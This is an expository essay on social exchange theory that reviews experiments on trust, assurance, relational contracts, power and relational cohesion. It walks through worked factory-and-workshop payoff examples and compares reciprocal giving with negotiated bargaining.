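Kuwabara and Sheldon (2012), in *Temporal Dynamics of Social Exchange and the Development of Solidarity*, adopt Molm's definition of trust as a person's belief that a partner will not exploit them. Toshio and Midori Yamagishi's 1994 theory distinguishes two grounds for this belief. People have trust when they expect good treatment because of the partner's character or goodwill, and assurance when they expect it because the partner would lose by behaving badly. The factory has assurance if the workshop must pay a fine for each faulty part, but its owner trusts the workshop if he or she thinks it would send good parts even when nobody could check them.

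After ten good batches from the same workshop, an owner may think well of it, or may simply reason that it would not risk losing the eleventh order. Contracts make it harder to learn whether the good opinion is deserved. Kuwabara and Sheldon note that binding contracts can undermine trust, because people credit the partner's good conduct to the contract. This would help explain why Molm and colleagues found stronger trust between people who gave to each other without agreements than between people who negotiated.

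An advantaged person can get assurance through contracts and inspections, or by making the relationship valuable enough that the partner won't want to lose it. The second method requires leaving the partner a reasonable share.

### What a reliable partner is worth

A factory can gain by staying with a steady partner. Suppose a good batch of parts is worth 30 points to the factory and costs a workshop 6 to make, so a good trade creates 24 points to divide, as in the three-person line. A bad batch is worth nothing and costs nothing to make, and the factory can't tell the difference until it has paid. Workshop B has always delivered good batches at a price of 16, which leaves 14 points for the factory and 10 for B. Workshop C, which the factory has never tried, offers a batch for 7.

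The factory keeps 23 points if C delivers and loses 7 if C cheats. With a 60 per cent chance that C delivers, C's offer is worth 0.6 × 23 − 0.4 × 7 = 11 points on average, 3 fewer than B's. The factory should accept C's offer only if the chance that C delivers is above 70 per cent.

The low price also makes cheating more likely. A workshop saves 6 points by sending a bad batch, whatever the price. At a price of 16, it loses 10 points as soon as the factory takes the next order elsewhere. At a price of 7, it loses only 1 point per order, so it gains by cheating unless it expects at least six more orders. If the factory used C's offer to push B's price down to 7, it would remove B's main reason to be honest.

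The factory could place a trial order with C, giving up 3 points on average for the chance to find a partner worth 9 points more per round than B. With many rounds ahead, the trial looks worthwhile. But C could deliver one good batch to win the factory's confidence and cheat on the next, so the trial is most informative when C has a lasting reason to be honest.

A factory that cares only about points could therefore stay with B and refuse a much better price. However, the example does not show that it should pay as much as 16. If B expects three more orders, any price above 8 makes honesty worthwhile, and the factory could keep almost 22 of the 24 points. Prudence explains why an advantaged buyer would leave something for the partner, but not why the two would split the points evenly.

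### Markets where sellers can mislead buyers

The sociologist Peter Kollock drew on a contrast between the markets for rice and rubber. A buyer can judge the quality of rice on the spot, but the quality of raw rubber shows only after processing. Cheshire and Cook (2004) explain in *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* that rice buyers have less reason to commit to one seller, so they remain open to new partners, while rubber buyers do better to stay with a seller who has proved reliable.

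Kollock's *The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (1994) compared two laboratory markets. In one, participants knew the true value of the goods while they bargained. In the other, they learned it only afterward, so a trader could misrepresent the goods. Cheshire and Cook report that participants in the uncertain market were more likely to form commitments. They kept dealing with people who had described their goods honestly, although new partners might have offered more profitable trades. The two markets also differed significantly in how much participants trusted each other and how concerned they were about their own and others' reputations.

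Kollock's experiment shows that uncertainty alone can produce commitment. It supports the first half of the argument about restraint, that people will forgo a possible gain to keep a tested partner. But because it varied what people knew and not how powerful they were, it does not show how much an advantaged person would forgo.

In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe let participants stay with a current partner or enter a pool of unknown ones. According to Cheshire and Cook, the researchers varied the design several times but always made the expected value of leaving higher than the returns from staying. Participants still gave up sizeable amounts to avoid the risk of opportunism. Uncertainty about either the likelihood or the size of a loss promoted commitment.

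The factory earns more on average by staying with B and refusing C's offer, but these participants earned less on average by staying. Somebody who wanted only the highest average payoff would have left. The participants may have disliked risk, or disliked the thought of a stranger cheating them more than an equally large loss from bad luck.

People with low general trust, or trust in other people at large, formed commitments more often. The effect also appeared in two earlier experiments, reported in Japanese journals in *Trust and commitment formation* (Yamagishi, Yamagishi and colleagues, 1995) and *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty* (Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues, 1996). So in an uncertain market, a loyal customer may be someone who has little trust in other people. Cheshire and Cook add that people with high general trust are more willing to take risks and search longer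 for new partners.

Yamagishi observes in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* that many people believe Japanese business relations rest on high trust, while writers such as Tocqueville and Fukuyama described Americans as highly trusting. The distinction between trust and assurance could reconcile these impressions, since long-standing business ties may give people assurance about their regular partners without making them trust strangers. Cheshire and Cook describe a later experiment in which Americans and Japanese could entrust coins to a partner, who chose whether to return them. People entrusted and cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when they got a new one at random each time. With random partners, Americans and Japanese cooperated equally often.

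### A market with and without enforcement

*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) reports a market experiment that shows how an advantaged buyer and a disadvantaged seller divide the gains, which none of the results above shows. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) describes the experiment's design and results again to compare them with a later experiment.

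Each session had seven buyers, ten sellers and 15 rounds. Buyers and sellers could each make only one trade per round, so at least three sellers had no deal in any round. The buyers therefore had an advantage like A's in the three-person line. They could make a public offer to everybody or a private offer to one seller, whom they knew only by an identification number. Each offer stated a price between 1 and 100 and the quality the buyer wanted, from 1 to 10. Each step of quality was worth 10 points to the buyer, while the seller's cost rose from nothing at quality 1 to 18 points at quality 10. A buyer without a deal earned nothing, and a seller without one earned 5 points.

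In the first version of the market, the experimenters enforced the quality that buyers and sellers had agreed on. In the second, sellers could take the money and deliver any quality they liked, and each participant kept one ID number throughout, so buyers could return to sellers who had treated them well. The third differed only in that participants received new ID numbers each round, so they could not recognise past partners.

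| Version of the market | Average quality | Average price | Buyer's earnings per trade | Seller's earnings per trade | Trades in relations of six or more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality enforced | 9.3 | 33 | 60 | 17 | 4% |
| Quality not enforced, fixed numbers | 6.9 | 40 | 29 | 29 | 45% |
| Quality not enforced, new numbers each round | 3.3 | 24 | 9 | 21 | none |

Without enforcement, buyers in the market with fixed numbers earned 31 points less per trade. Sellers gained 12 of those points, and the other 19 were lost because quality was lower. The buyers' share of the gains fell from 78 per cent to half, although just as many sellers competed for their business.

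Buyers who could recognise their partners paid 16 points more per trade than buyers who could not, yet still earned 20 points more. Among trades with fixed numbers, each extra point of price went with about 0.14 extra steps of quality, worth 1.4 points to the buyer. This may be partly because buyers offered higher prices to sellers who had already proved reliable, as buyers in steady partnerships do.

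Buyers offered their current partner 49 points on average, compared with 25 in public offers. A seller who cheated could save at most 18 points but risked losing an offer about 24 points better than the public one. When sellers delivered the quality buyers had asked for, buyers offered to renew the deal about 80 per cent of the time, and sellers accepted 98 per cent of renewal offers.

The last rounds help show whether people were being prudent. In the market with fixed ID numbers, quality dropped towards the end, when sellers had fewer future orders to lose, but there was no such drop when participants got new numbers each round. Brown and colleagues also found that the prices buyers offered current partners depended less on past quality in the final round than in the rounds just before it. If buyers had simply wanted to reward good service, the last round should have made no difference.

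Prudence alone does not fully explain the sellers' behavior, because everyone knew when the experiment would end. A seller who cared only about points would deliver the lowest quality in round 15 whatever happened before. Buyers would foresee this and pay the minimum in that round, so sellers would gain nothing by delivering higher quality in round 14. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

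Brown and colleagues propose that some sellers are fair, meaning that they deliver the agreed quality if the deal gives them at least half of the gains. For a batch of quality 10, this requires a price of 59, which leaves each side 41 points. Selfish sellers then have a reason to imitate fair ones until near the end, because cheating once gains them 18 points but may lose them up to 36 in each later round, the difference between the 41 points from this deal and the 5 that a seller earns without a deal. Without any good faith, a buyer can do no better than pay 5 for a batch of quality 1, which leaves the buyer 5 points.

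This can explain an even split even if buyers care only about points. They pay half because fair sellers demand it and selfish sellers pretend to be fair. Selfish sellers stop pretending in the final round, so paying 59 then makes sense only if at least 60 per cent of sellers are fair. When sellers got new numbers each round, and so gained nothing from a good reputation, 17 per cent of them left buyers less than a tenth of the gains on average, and another 17 per cent left them more than 40 per cent.

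In the 2011 paper, Brown and colleagues reversed the advantage by putting ten buyers in the market with seven sellers. When quality was enforceable, the sellers earned 56 points per trade and the buyers 23. Without enforcement, the sellers earned 44 and the buyers 13, so the sellers' share rose slightly, from 71 to 77 per cent. Buyers could not cheat the powerful sellers, who received the agreed price whatever they delivered. Only 23 per cent of trades took place in relations of six or more rounds, and sellers turned down more than a quarter of their current buyers' renewal offers, usually for an outside offer that was at least as good. Uncertainty seems to restrain powerful people when they are the ones who could be cheated.

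Uncertainty still weakened the effect of position on price. Giving sellers the advantage raised the average price by about 40 points when quality was enforceable, but by only 14 when quality was not enforceable and people could recognise their partners.

In *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?*, Linardi and Camerer (2010) replicated the basic pattern of high quality in private deals and low quality in public ones with two different groups of participants. They then added random downturns in which buyers could not hire anyone for three rounds. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study as evidence that relationships can survive such shocks.

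### How holding power affects trust

If advantaged people restrain themselves because they value a reliable partner, it matters how readily they believe a partner is reliable. In *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015) varied how much participants depended on their partner, and recorded how much they said they trusted the partner and how they acted. More powerful participants trusted their partners less. The researchers tested this in four studies using several designs and measures (Stanford News, 2015).

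Models of rational choice predict instead that the weaker side will be more suspicious, because the workshops should realise that the factory can easily replace them and so has little reason to treat them well. Schilke and colleagues explain their result by motivated cognition, the tendency to reach conclusions that one would like to be true. Participants with little power were more hopeful, so they saw their partners as kinder and trusted them more. In the Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015), Martin Reimann says that weaker people find it too uncomfortable to think that a powerful partner may also be predatory.

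*Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2016) extends the same researchers' earlier claim to lasting power and to trust in people generally, which brings it closer to Yamagishi's work. If power lowers general trust, and people with low general trust commit sooner under uncertainty, then advantaged people in an uncertain market should be especially reluctant to leave a partner they have tested. Having power would then partly discourage people from using it. However, Yamagishi and colleagues compared more and less trusting people, while Schilke and colleagues changed people's positions, so the two effects may not combine in this way.

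Low trust could also prevent a good relationship from starting. Brown and colleagues found that successful long relations had generous sharing and high quality from the beginning. A suspicious buyer who starts with a low offer will probably get low quality, and may take this as proof that the suspicion was justified. Such a buyer might also prefer inspections and penalties, which provide assurance without requiring a generous price.

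The disadvantaged side's greater trust does little to protect it. For example, a workshop that wants to believe in the factory's goodwill may not ask for a minimum order or look for a second customer.

### When the restraint disappears

In the illustrative example, the factory stays with B because it cannot be sure that C will deliver. If the factory could test each batch before paying, C's offer would be sure to yield 23 points, and the factory would earn 9 points less per round by staying with B. Any remaining restraint would need another explanation, such as attachment to B or a concern for fairness.

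Enforceable contracts have the same effect. When the experimenters enforced quality, 89 per cent of trades took place between partners who did not deal with each other in the next round, and participants were indifferent about whom they traded with. *Contractual Incompleteness and the Nature of Market Interactions*, an earlier version of Brown, Falk and Fehr's 2004 paper, reports that the buyers, who were fewer than the sellers, tried to take all the gains, which caused much disagreement over terms. They did not completely succeed, as sellers still earned 17 points per trade, 12 more than they would have earned without trading.

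Public reputations can also replace a steady partner, because a buyer who can see a stranger's record needs less personal experience with them. Cheshire and Cook describe an experiment by Yamagishi and Masafumi Matsuda on internet trading, in which participants rated each other's honesty. Negative ratings produced higher quality at first, but dishonest traders learned to escape them by taking new identities. Positive ratings worked better in the long run, since a trader who changed identity would lose them.

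## Emotional attachment and relational cohesion

A factory owner who can test every batch before paying might still refuse a stranger's lower price after years of dealing with the same workshop, because the relationship has come to matter in itself. Exchange theorists long paid little attention to this possibility. Lawler and Thye find that unsurprising, since the tradition starts by assuming that people are self-interested and want to increase their rewards.

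From the early 1990s, Lawler, Yoon and later Thye developed a theory of relational cohesion, the partners' perception of their relation as a unit that holds them together. Thye, Yoon and Lawler (2002), in *The theory of relational cohesion*, treat this perception as the main cause of commitment. They wanted to explain why pairs of people become committed rather than why powerful people hold back, so the theory applies only by extension to someone like A in the three-person line.

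### From dependence to commitment

According to relational cohesion theory, mutual need leads two people to agree often, and frequent agreement makes them feel good. The good feeling leads them to see themselves as a unit, which they then want to preserve.

The chain begins with total and relative power. Suppose two people have 24 points to divide, and each could get something from another partner instead. The table gives the number of whole-number divisions that would leave both better off than they would be elsewhere. The last column shows what each would receive if both first took what they could get elsewhere and then split the rest equally.

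| Points available elsewhere | Divisions better for both | Split after counting outside options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3 | 12–12 |
| 4 and 4 | 15 | 12–12 |
| 7 and 7 | 9 | 12–12 |
| 10 and 4 | 9 | 15–9 |

When both outside options fall from 10 points to 4, the two people depend on each other more, and the number of acceptable divisions rises from 3 to 15. A clumsy offer is then less likely to end the negotiation. Lawler and Yoon argue more generally that greater total power gives each side more room to adapt to the other's behaviour.

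In each of the last two rows, the outside options add up to 14 points and nine divisions are acceptable, so inequality does not reduce the room for agreement. But when the options are unequal, the person with the better one can claim 15 points because outside options should count, while the other can claim that 12–12 is fair. When the options are equal, both principles lead to 12–12. Lawler and Yoon point out that stronger parties tend to argue that power should count, and weaker ones that shares should be equal, so they expected fewer agreements between unequal partners.

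Agreement then has to produce emotion. Lawler (2010), in *Relational Cohesion Theory*, writes that people get an "emotional buzz" from completing an exchange and feel bad when they fail to complete one. The buzz comes partly from the points they earn and partly from having done something difficult with another person. Negotiation should produce this feeling fairly strongly, because the two sides want different things and neither knows whether they will agree. The emotions are still mild, such as satisfaction or interest.

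If the pleasant feeling keeps returning with the same person, the two begin to think of themselves as having a relationship, distinct from their other dealings. Lawler and Yoon borrow from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann the idea that such a relationship becomes a "third force" that influences both people. Valuing the relationship is different from liking the partner. A factory owner might like the person who runs a workshop and feel nothing when that person retires and the orders move elsewhere. Another might find the same person irritating but value the long connection between the two firms.

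The last link depends on a sense of control. Reaching agreements makes an uncertain situation feel more manageable, and since neither person could have reached them alone, both give the relation some of the credit. They then act to maintain it, even at some sacrifice. Lawler stresses that each link is necessary, so this kind of commitment will not form if the structure does not bring the same people together repeatedly, if their agreements do not make them feel good, or if they enjoy the agreements without coming to see the relation as cohesive.

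The theory also has a starting condition, which Lawler and Yoon take from George Homans. Each person must have an alternative partner who is likely to offer less than the current one. The current agreements need not be the best possible.

### Gifts, loyalty and a risky investment

The experiments use the four-person line and focus on the two people in the middle. Each is a better partner for the other than the person at the end of the line is. The experimenters vary how good the end partners are as outside options. Making both options worse raises total power, and making one better than the other creates unequal power.

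Lawler and Yoon describe two early experiments of this type. Two participants, each representing an organisation, negotiated the price of a product over 8 to 10 simulated years, with up to five rounds of offers per year. Each agreement lasted one year. After several years, the participants could also give each other gifts. Gifts had to be unilateral and different in kind from what was being negotiated, so they could not serve as concessions on price. Participants did not learn how many gifts they had received until the experiment was over, so they could not use a gift to obtain one in return.

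The first experiment, published in 1993, compared pairs with equal and unequal power. Equal pairs agreed more often, and more frequent agreement was associated with more positive emotion, which was in turn associated with more gifts. In the second experiment, by Lawler, Yoon, Baker and Large, pairs with high total power showed the same pattern relative to pairs with low total power. Participants with high total power also described their relationship as closer in a questionnaire afterwards, and the number of agreements accounted for this difference.

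In the first experiment, equal power had little or no effect on gifts except through agreement and emotion. Lawler and Yoon had decided in advance that a direct effect of power would mean people were responding to the payoffs the structure offered, while an effect only through emotion would suggest attachment. Neither study tested the third step in the proposed process, because neither measured whether participants saw their relation as a unit.

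The experimenters measured both pleasure about what had happened and interest or excitement about what was to come. Frequent agreement made people more interested in continuing, and this interest, rather than pleasure, led them to give more gifts. Pleasure depended mainly on how many points they had earned. These results do not fit a simple account in which people give gifts to repay pleasant treatment.

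Lawler and Yoon (1996), in *Commitment in exchange relations*, report three further experiments, which supported the full theory, including the role of perceived cohesion. The National Science Foundation funded three experiments, one on each of the same three forms of commitment. The plan was to assign 80 same-sex pairs to one of four conditions in each experiment, for a total of 480 people. Using same-sex pairs kept differences between men and women from affecting who had power over whom.

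One form of commitment is staying with a partner when an alternative becomes as good or better, a second is giving token gifts, and a third is investing in a joint venture that a partner can exploit. Suppose each person can put 10 points into a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally. If both invest, each ends with 15 points. If only one does, that person ends with 7.5 and the partner, who kept 10 points, ends with 17.5. A person who invests must believe that the partner will too, or care enough about the venture to take the chance.

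Of these measures, staying is the most relevant to the use of power, since it can stop the bidding. A gift shows that someone will give up something for the partner, but a token gift does not show whether the same person would give up 9 of 23 points. Investing in the venture shows trust more than generosity, because an investor expects to gain if the partner also invests. None of the three shows how the partners divide the points when they bargain.

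### Emotion or reduced uncertainty

Two older explanations also connect frequent exchange to commitment. One is that partners become more predictable. The other, which Tallman, Gray and Leik proposed in 1991, is that they come to like each other more. In both cases people stay because they benefit. Lawler and Yoon at first claimed that their own theory covered both, since the good feelings that agreements produce would lead to liking and predictability. By 1996 they had concluded, more modestly, that emotion and reduced uncertainty are complementary and that each contributes to commitment.

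The experiments cannot fully separate the effects of agreement, emotion and knowledge of the partner. The experimenters assigned power at random, so differences in power did cause the differences in agreement. But they did not assign agreement or emotion. A pair who got on well from the start would probably agree more, feel better and give more gifts, even if agreeing had no effect on their feelings. Pairs who agree more often also learn more about each other, so emotion and knowledge increase together.

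The distinction between interest and pleasure is ambiguous for the same reason. Someone who expects many more profitable deals with a partner has good reason to be excited, even without being attached to the partner or the relation. The excitement might then reflect the expected profits rather than cause commitment.

The gifts are harder to explain by predictability. It is a good reason to stay with a partner, but not to give the partner something, particularly when the partner will not know until the experiment ends. The gifts could still express gratitude for earlier concessions or a habit of politeness participants already had. Neither motive is a calculation about future profit, so the gifts are the best evidence in this research that participants acted on something other than self-interest.

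Studies in which experimenters set the mood provide better evidence that emotion can change bargaining. In a 1986 study by Carnevale and Isen, discussed in Lawler and Yoon's 1995 chapter, people in a good mood who bargained face to face used fewer contentious tactics and reached agreements with a higher combined value for the two sides. Kramer, Newton and Pommerenke replicated this in 1993 and found that people in a good mood were also more optimistic about later negotiations. Since the mood did not come from the partner's behaviour, it could not have been a by-product of learning about the partner.

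These studies fill only part of the gap. A larger total does not show that the stronger person took a smaller share, and a mood that an experimenter creates beforehand is not an attachment to a relation. The effect on optimism also makes the two explanations harder to separate in principle, because if feeling good leads people to expect good things, then emotion is one way a partner comes to seem safe.

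A more decisive experiment would have one group negotiate 20 agreements with a partner, while another group watched a recording of somebody else doing so and then took over that person's position. Both groups would know equally well how the partner behaves, but only the first would have accomplished anything with the partner. If the first group then stayed with the partner longer when a better offer arrived, information could not explain the difference.

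### Joint tasks and shared credit

Repeated success does not always attach people to those they succeed with. A salesperson who closes 50 deals may feel excellent after each one and credit only their own talent. According to Lawler's affect theory of social exchange (2001), attachment depends on whom or what people credit for their feelings. The more joint a task is, the harder it is to tell whose effort produced the result, and the more people credit their relation or group.

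Two people carrying a piano up a staircase share responsibility in this sense because neither could do any of it alone, while two people painting separate rooms of a house do not, even if both are proud of the house. Lawler infers that repeated success should have a strong effect on cohesion if people credit everyone involved, but no effect if they credit only themselves.

This let the theory cover more than bargaining pairs. In 2000 Lawler, Thye and Yoon applied it to three people working on a joint venture. In 2008 they compared productive, negotiated, reciprocal and generalised exchange. In productive exchange, people contribute to something none of them could make alone, as the members of a band do. In generalised exchange, people give to one person and receive from another, as when a driver helps a stranded stranger and hopes someone else will stop for them one day. Lawler reasoned that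 productive exchange is the most joint of the four and generalised the least.

Lawler reports that frequent exchange led to positive feelings, which in turn led to perceived cohesion, in three-person ventures, in four-person networks and across different forms of exchange. The reasoning also implies that negotiation, where two people produce one agreement, should bind partners more than separate acts of giving. Molm and colleagues argue the opposite.

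Power affects how actors assign credit for an exchange. When A in the three-person line gets 23 points because B and C have outbid each other, A has done little jointly with either of them. A may credit the result to skill or to having a good position. B may be relieved to have a deal at all but is unlikely to see a 23–1 division as a shared success. A strong position therefore weakens attachment even if A reaches an agreement in every round.

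### Attachment when power is unequal

The theory fits best in relations where there is little power to restrain. Equal partners agree more often, feel better and become more committed than unequal partners, but neither has an advantage to give up. The stronger partner in an unequal relation has an advantage but, according to the theory, less reason not to use it. Lawler and Yoon's 1998 experiment, in which good feelings grew only between equals, is consistent with this. If attachment were the main reason powerful people hold back, we would expect restraint to decline as their advantage grows.

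That is roughly what happens in the three-person line, where people in A's position take nearly everything. But the same pattern would appear without any attachment if the stronger bidding in that network simply raised A's share, so the result is compatible with the theory but gives it no particular support.

The starting condition is also a problem, because the alternative has to be worse than the current partner while the attachment forms. In the three-person line, C outbids B in the second round, after A and B have made a single deal, which leaves no time for attachment to develop. The condition can be met when the advantage arrives later. Suppose the factory and one workshop have dealt as equals for ten years, each with few other options, and a second workshop then opens nearby and offers a lower price. The factory now has structural power over its old partner, but it gained that power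 after the relation had already become valuable to it.

The first of the three commitment measures comes close to this situation, since it concerns people who stay although an alternative has become as good or better. So attachment may restrain people who gain power over an existing partner much more than people who start out with it. An experimenter could test this by running the three-person line in two versions, one with C present from the beginning and one where C joins only after A and B have made 20 deals on equal terms. If attachment matters, A should resist C's offers longer in the second version. If agreements are binding, C cannot cheat, so caution about strangers would explain little of the difference.

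A strong actor might also become attached to the whole group rather than to one partner. After 20 rounds in the three-person line, A has completed 20 exchanges, while B and C have completed about 10 each. If completing exchanges makes people feel good, A should have the warmest view of the group, even without a special bond with B or C. The person with the most power could then also be the most inclined to help the others.

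In *The emergence of embedded relations and group formation in networks of competition* (2011), Thye, Lawler and Yoon asked when self-interested people who compete in a small network come to form a group, meaning that they see themselves as members and share resources with each other despite the competition. They argued that a network encourages this partly through its potential to include everyone in exchanges.

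The four-person line has this potential, but a strong-power network does not. In a strong-power network, the people who are repeatedly excluded would share little of A's warmth toward the group, and a group that only one member believes in will probably not last. Thye and colleagues' argument therefore reduces the difficulty in weak-power networks but leaves it nearly unchanged in strong-power ones, where the amounts at stake are largest.

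Group feeling seems the more promising explanation where it exists, since a shared group identity reduced exploitation in the 1998 experiment. Group feeling would also give A a reason to spread deals around instead of leaving C with nothing.

### Car makers and their suppliers

Relations between companies offer a rough comparison. In a survey, buyers at Ford and Chrysler answered questions about 151 relationships with 113 car-parts suppliers. The researchers measured how much the manufacturer and the supplier depended on each other, and how well the relationship served the manufacturer on price, quality, flexibility and other measures.

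Manufacturers did better where total dependence was higher. A relationship one standard deviation (a typical distance) above the average in total dependence scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale of performance. Relationships that work well also attract more business, which makes the two firms more dependent on each other. The researchers estimated both effects together, and the benefit of total dependence remained.

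Manufacturers did slightly worse in relationships where they had power over their suppliers, although the researchers had also expected them to gain from it. The researchers suggest that squeezing a supplier increases the manufacturer's share of the gains but reduces the total, because a resentful supplier cooperates less. One buyer told them that "bullying the supplier does not pay in the long run". The total cannot shrink this way in the three-person line, where A always divides the same 24 points, however badly A has treated B.

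The survey gives weaker support to the emotional part of the theory. Total dependence improved performance mainly because the firms worked together more on matters such as design and cost and gave each other better information. It had no significant effect on buyers' trust in their suppliers. The researchers did not measure emotion, and even a company that cared only about profit would want detailed, accurate information from a supplier it could not easily replace. A manufacturer that understood the damage done by squeezing suppliers could hold back out of prudence alone.

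Suppliers held the advantage in 72 of the 151 relationships, yet the manufacturers did no worse in those, so the suppliers seem to have left their power unused. The same happens in the laboratory, where Molm found in 1981 that differences in power explained at most 28 per cent of the variation in how much people used it. Attachment might explain some of the suppliers' restraint, but the researchers' interviews suggest reasons other than goodwill. Most suppliers were small firms with little money or management time for a fight, and they were intimidated by customers who could use their own power against them in other dealings.

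## Reciprocal giving compared with negotiated agreements

Car makers and their suppliers sign contracts, but people at the two firms also do each other favours that no contract mentions. A supplier's engineer might stay late to fix a fault in a part, and months later the buyer might pass on early news of a large order. Nobody sets a rate for these favours or has to return them. Linda Molm, a sociologist at the University of Arizona, and her colleagues point out that the founders of exchange theory had this kind of giving in mind and left bargaining out, whereas most later theorists studied only bargaining with binding agreements. The bidding that raises A's share to 23 of 24 points in the three-person line might therefore be a feature of bargaining and not of power in general. From the late 1990s, Molm and her colleagues tested this by running experiments on both forms of exchange.

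### How an advantage shows when nobody bargains

In negotiated agreements, people with more power get better terms. Reciprocal giving has no agreed terms, so their advantage appears in how seldom they give back.

Suppose everyone in the three-person line gives 12 points to one partner in each round. B and C can give only to A, while A has to choose between them. Giving does not reduce the giver's own points, but giving to one partner means not giving to another in that round. If A alternates between B and C, A receives 24 points per round, and B and C average 6 each.

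B gives A two gifts for every one A returns, although A has never asked for anything or turned anything down. The imbalance is a by-product of A's dealings with C. If A came to prefer C and gave to C four rounds in five, B would give five times for each gift from A, and A might never have thought about B. Molm, Collett and Schaefer (2006), in *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange*, compare this with a friend who often receives a dinner invitation and only occasionally returns it. A receiver of gifts can gain an advantage without doing anything, whereas a bargainer has to act, for example by refusing to concede. An influential politician can also receive favours from many supporters and repay only some of them, which is impossible in bargaining because every agreement gives something to both sides.

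Bidding has much less effect in reciprocal giving. When A passes over C, C cannot respond with a larger gift, because all gifts are the same size. C can only give more often, until it is giving in every round. C can also still give to A in rounds when A gives to B, since A can receive from both at once. In this example A receives 24 of the 36 points that change hands, or two-thirds, compared with 23 of 24 in bargaining. Some of the difference between the two forms may therefore come from the rules rather than from restraint.

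### Lower power use and the risk of losing a partner

For their 1999 experiment, Molm and colleagues expected the form of exchange to change how much the availability of other partners leads to power use, with less power use in reciprocal exchange. Neuhofer and colleagues report that average power use was lower when people gave than when they bargained. The 1999 results supported the general reasoning but only some of the specific predictions. Neuhofer and colleagues also report that Molm's group again found more unequal outcomes in bargaining in an experiment published in 2000.

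In negotiated agreements, powerful people also gained more from partners who depended on them heavily, while in reciprocal giving they gained more from partners who depended on them less.

A variation on the example shows how the second result can arise. Suppose C now has another partner besides A. B, who has no other partner, keeps giving to A as long as A gives back at least one round in four. C gives to A only as often as A gives to C. If A divides the gifts evenly, A receives 12 points per round from B and an average of 6 from C, for a total of 18. If A gives to C three rounds in four, A still receives 12 from B but now 9 from C, for a total of 21. A receives more by giving mostly to C because B keeps giving either way.

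Favouring C is risky because A does not know how much neglect B will accept. If B stops giving, A has only C, who is worth at most 12 points per round. Trying for 21 points instead of 18 is worthwhile only if A is at least two-thirds sure that B will keep giving. A cautious A would show prudent restraint by continuing to divide the gifts evenly, and B would then give twice for each gift received instead of four times.

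People who bargain also seem to prefer safety, like the powerful participants in a 1999 study who kept dealing with a more dependent partner. But a bargainer who tries for better terms and fails usually loses one round, while a giver who neglects a partner may find out too late that the gifts have stopped for good. Molm argued in 2003 that the form of exchange affects which motives a theory of self-interested people has to include, and she listed gain, avoiding losses, and reciprocity itself. She thought it also affects the relative weight a theory should give to learning from past results and to calculation.

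The two forms also require different time horizons, and the 1999 experiment raised new questions about this difference. A bargainer gets the points as soon as the two sides agree, but a giver gets nothing back until later, so giving makes sense only to someone thinking about future rounds. Looking ahead could increase or reduce power use. A far-sighted A can work out that B will put up with some neglect, but can also see how much it would lose without B. A short-sighted A sees neither and may neglect B by accident. Announcing the last round would show whether an A who had divided the gifts evenly did so out of caution.

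Position still affects power use when actors give reciprocally instead of negotiating. In a 2001 test, Molm and her colleagues found that valuable alternatives affected power use in both forms of exchange, whether alternative partners were plentiful or scarce.

### Trust with and without agreements

Earlier exchange theorists proposed that trust grows best where nothing guarantees a return, because only then can partners show that they deserve it. Molm and colleagues found support for this in 2000. Partners who gave reciprocally trusted each other more and felt stronger affective commitment than partners who negotiated agreements, and a partner's trustworthy behaviour had more effect on their trust.

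Neuhofer and colleagues report that more equal profits and regular dealings with a partner both raised trust and attachment among givers, but not among people who bargained. An advantaged person who gives back generously therefore gains some trust, whereas one who offers generous terms in bargaining may gain little. If the advantaged person values that trust, for instance because it will keep the partner giving through a bad spell, they have a selfish reason for restraint that is weaker in bargaining.

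Giving differs from binding agreements in both risk and uncertainty, so researchers later ran two experiments to separate their effects. They added risk to bargaining by letting people break their agreements. Trust then reached the level found between givers only if the partner was almost perfectly reliable. A likely reason is that an agreement sets a standard. If A promises B 10 points and delivers them nine times in ten, B remembers the broken promise, but if A gives to B in nine rounds out of ten without an agreement, there is no broken promise to remember.

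Experiments reduced the uncertainty of reciprocal exchange by having people tell each other what they intended to do. This raised trust in some networks and lowered it in others. Both effects are plausible, because hearing "I will give to you next" is reassuring, but if B hears "I will give to C again," B learns that the neglect is deliberate. Even where reciprocal and negotiated exchange produced equal trust, the trust between givers depended more on feeling and was more resilient.

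Resilient trust protects the weaker person but can also expose them to neglect. In the example with C's other partner, A could gain from favouring C only because B kept giving despite getting little back. The more disappointment B's trust can survive, the more A can neglect B before losing anything. A holds back for fear that B will leave, and B's trust weakens that restraint by making B less likely to leave.

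### Why the same inequality seems less fair when people bargain

In three experiments reported in *In the eye of the beholder*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (2003) found that people thought their partners less fair in negotiated exchange than in reciprocal giving, and were less willing to accept unequal exchanges with them. This was true at several levels of inequality and in several variants of each form of exchange. Theories of procedural justice, which concern how people judge the way a decision comes about, imply the opposite: people should think better of a partner with whom they have bargained, because both sides have a say, know the terms in advance and can refuse them.

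Neuhofer and colleagues add that people who bargained held their partners more responsible for the outcome, even when it was the same as in reciprocal exchange. They were also more likely to see the partner as untrustworthy, unhelpful, competitive and tough. They judged fairness by how many points they got, regardless of how often they made a deal, while people in reciprocal exchange judged it by how often the partner gave back and not by how much each gift was worth.

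Molm and her colleagues explain these judgements by the salience of conflict, meaning how prominent the clash of interests seems to the two partners. Every exchange has a cooperative side, because both people do better than they would without it, and a competitive side, because whatever one gives up the other gains. Bargaining makes the competitive side obvious. Someone who accepts 10 of 24 points sees that the partner has 14, while someone who gives and receives favours over a year has to remember and add them up. A bargainer who holds out for more is also plainly acting against the other person. And each extra point for one side is visibly a point less for the other, whereas in reciprocal exchange the loss from doing more than one's share is often indirect. If one spouse does most of the housework, the other gains time for a career, but no single chore transfers a promotion from one to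 the other.

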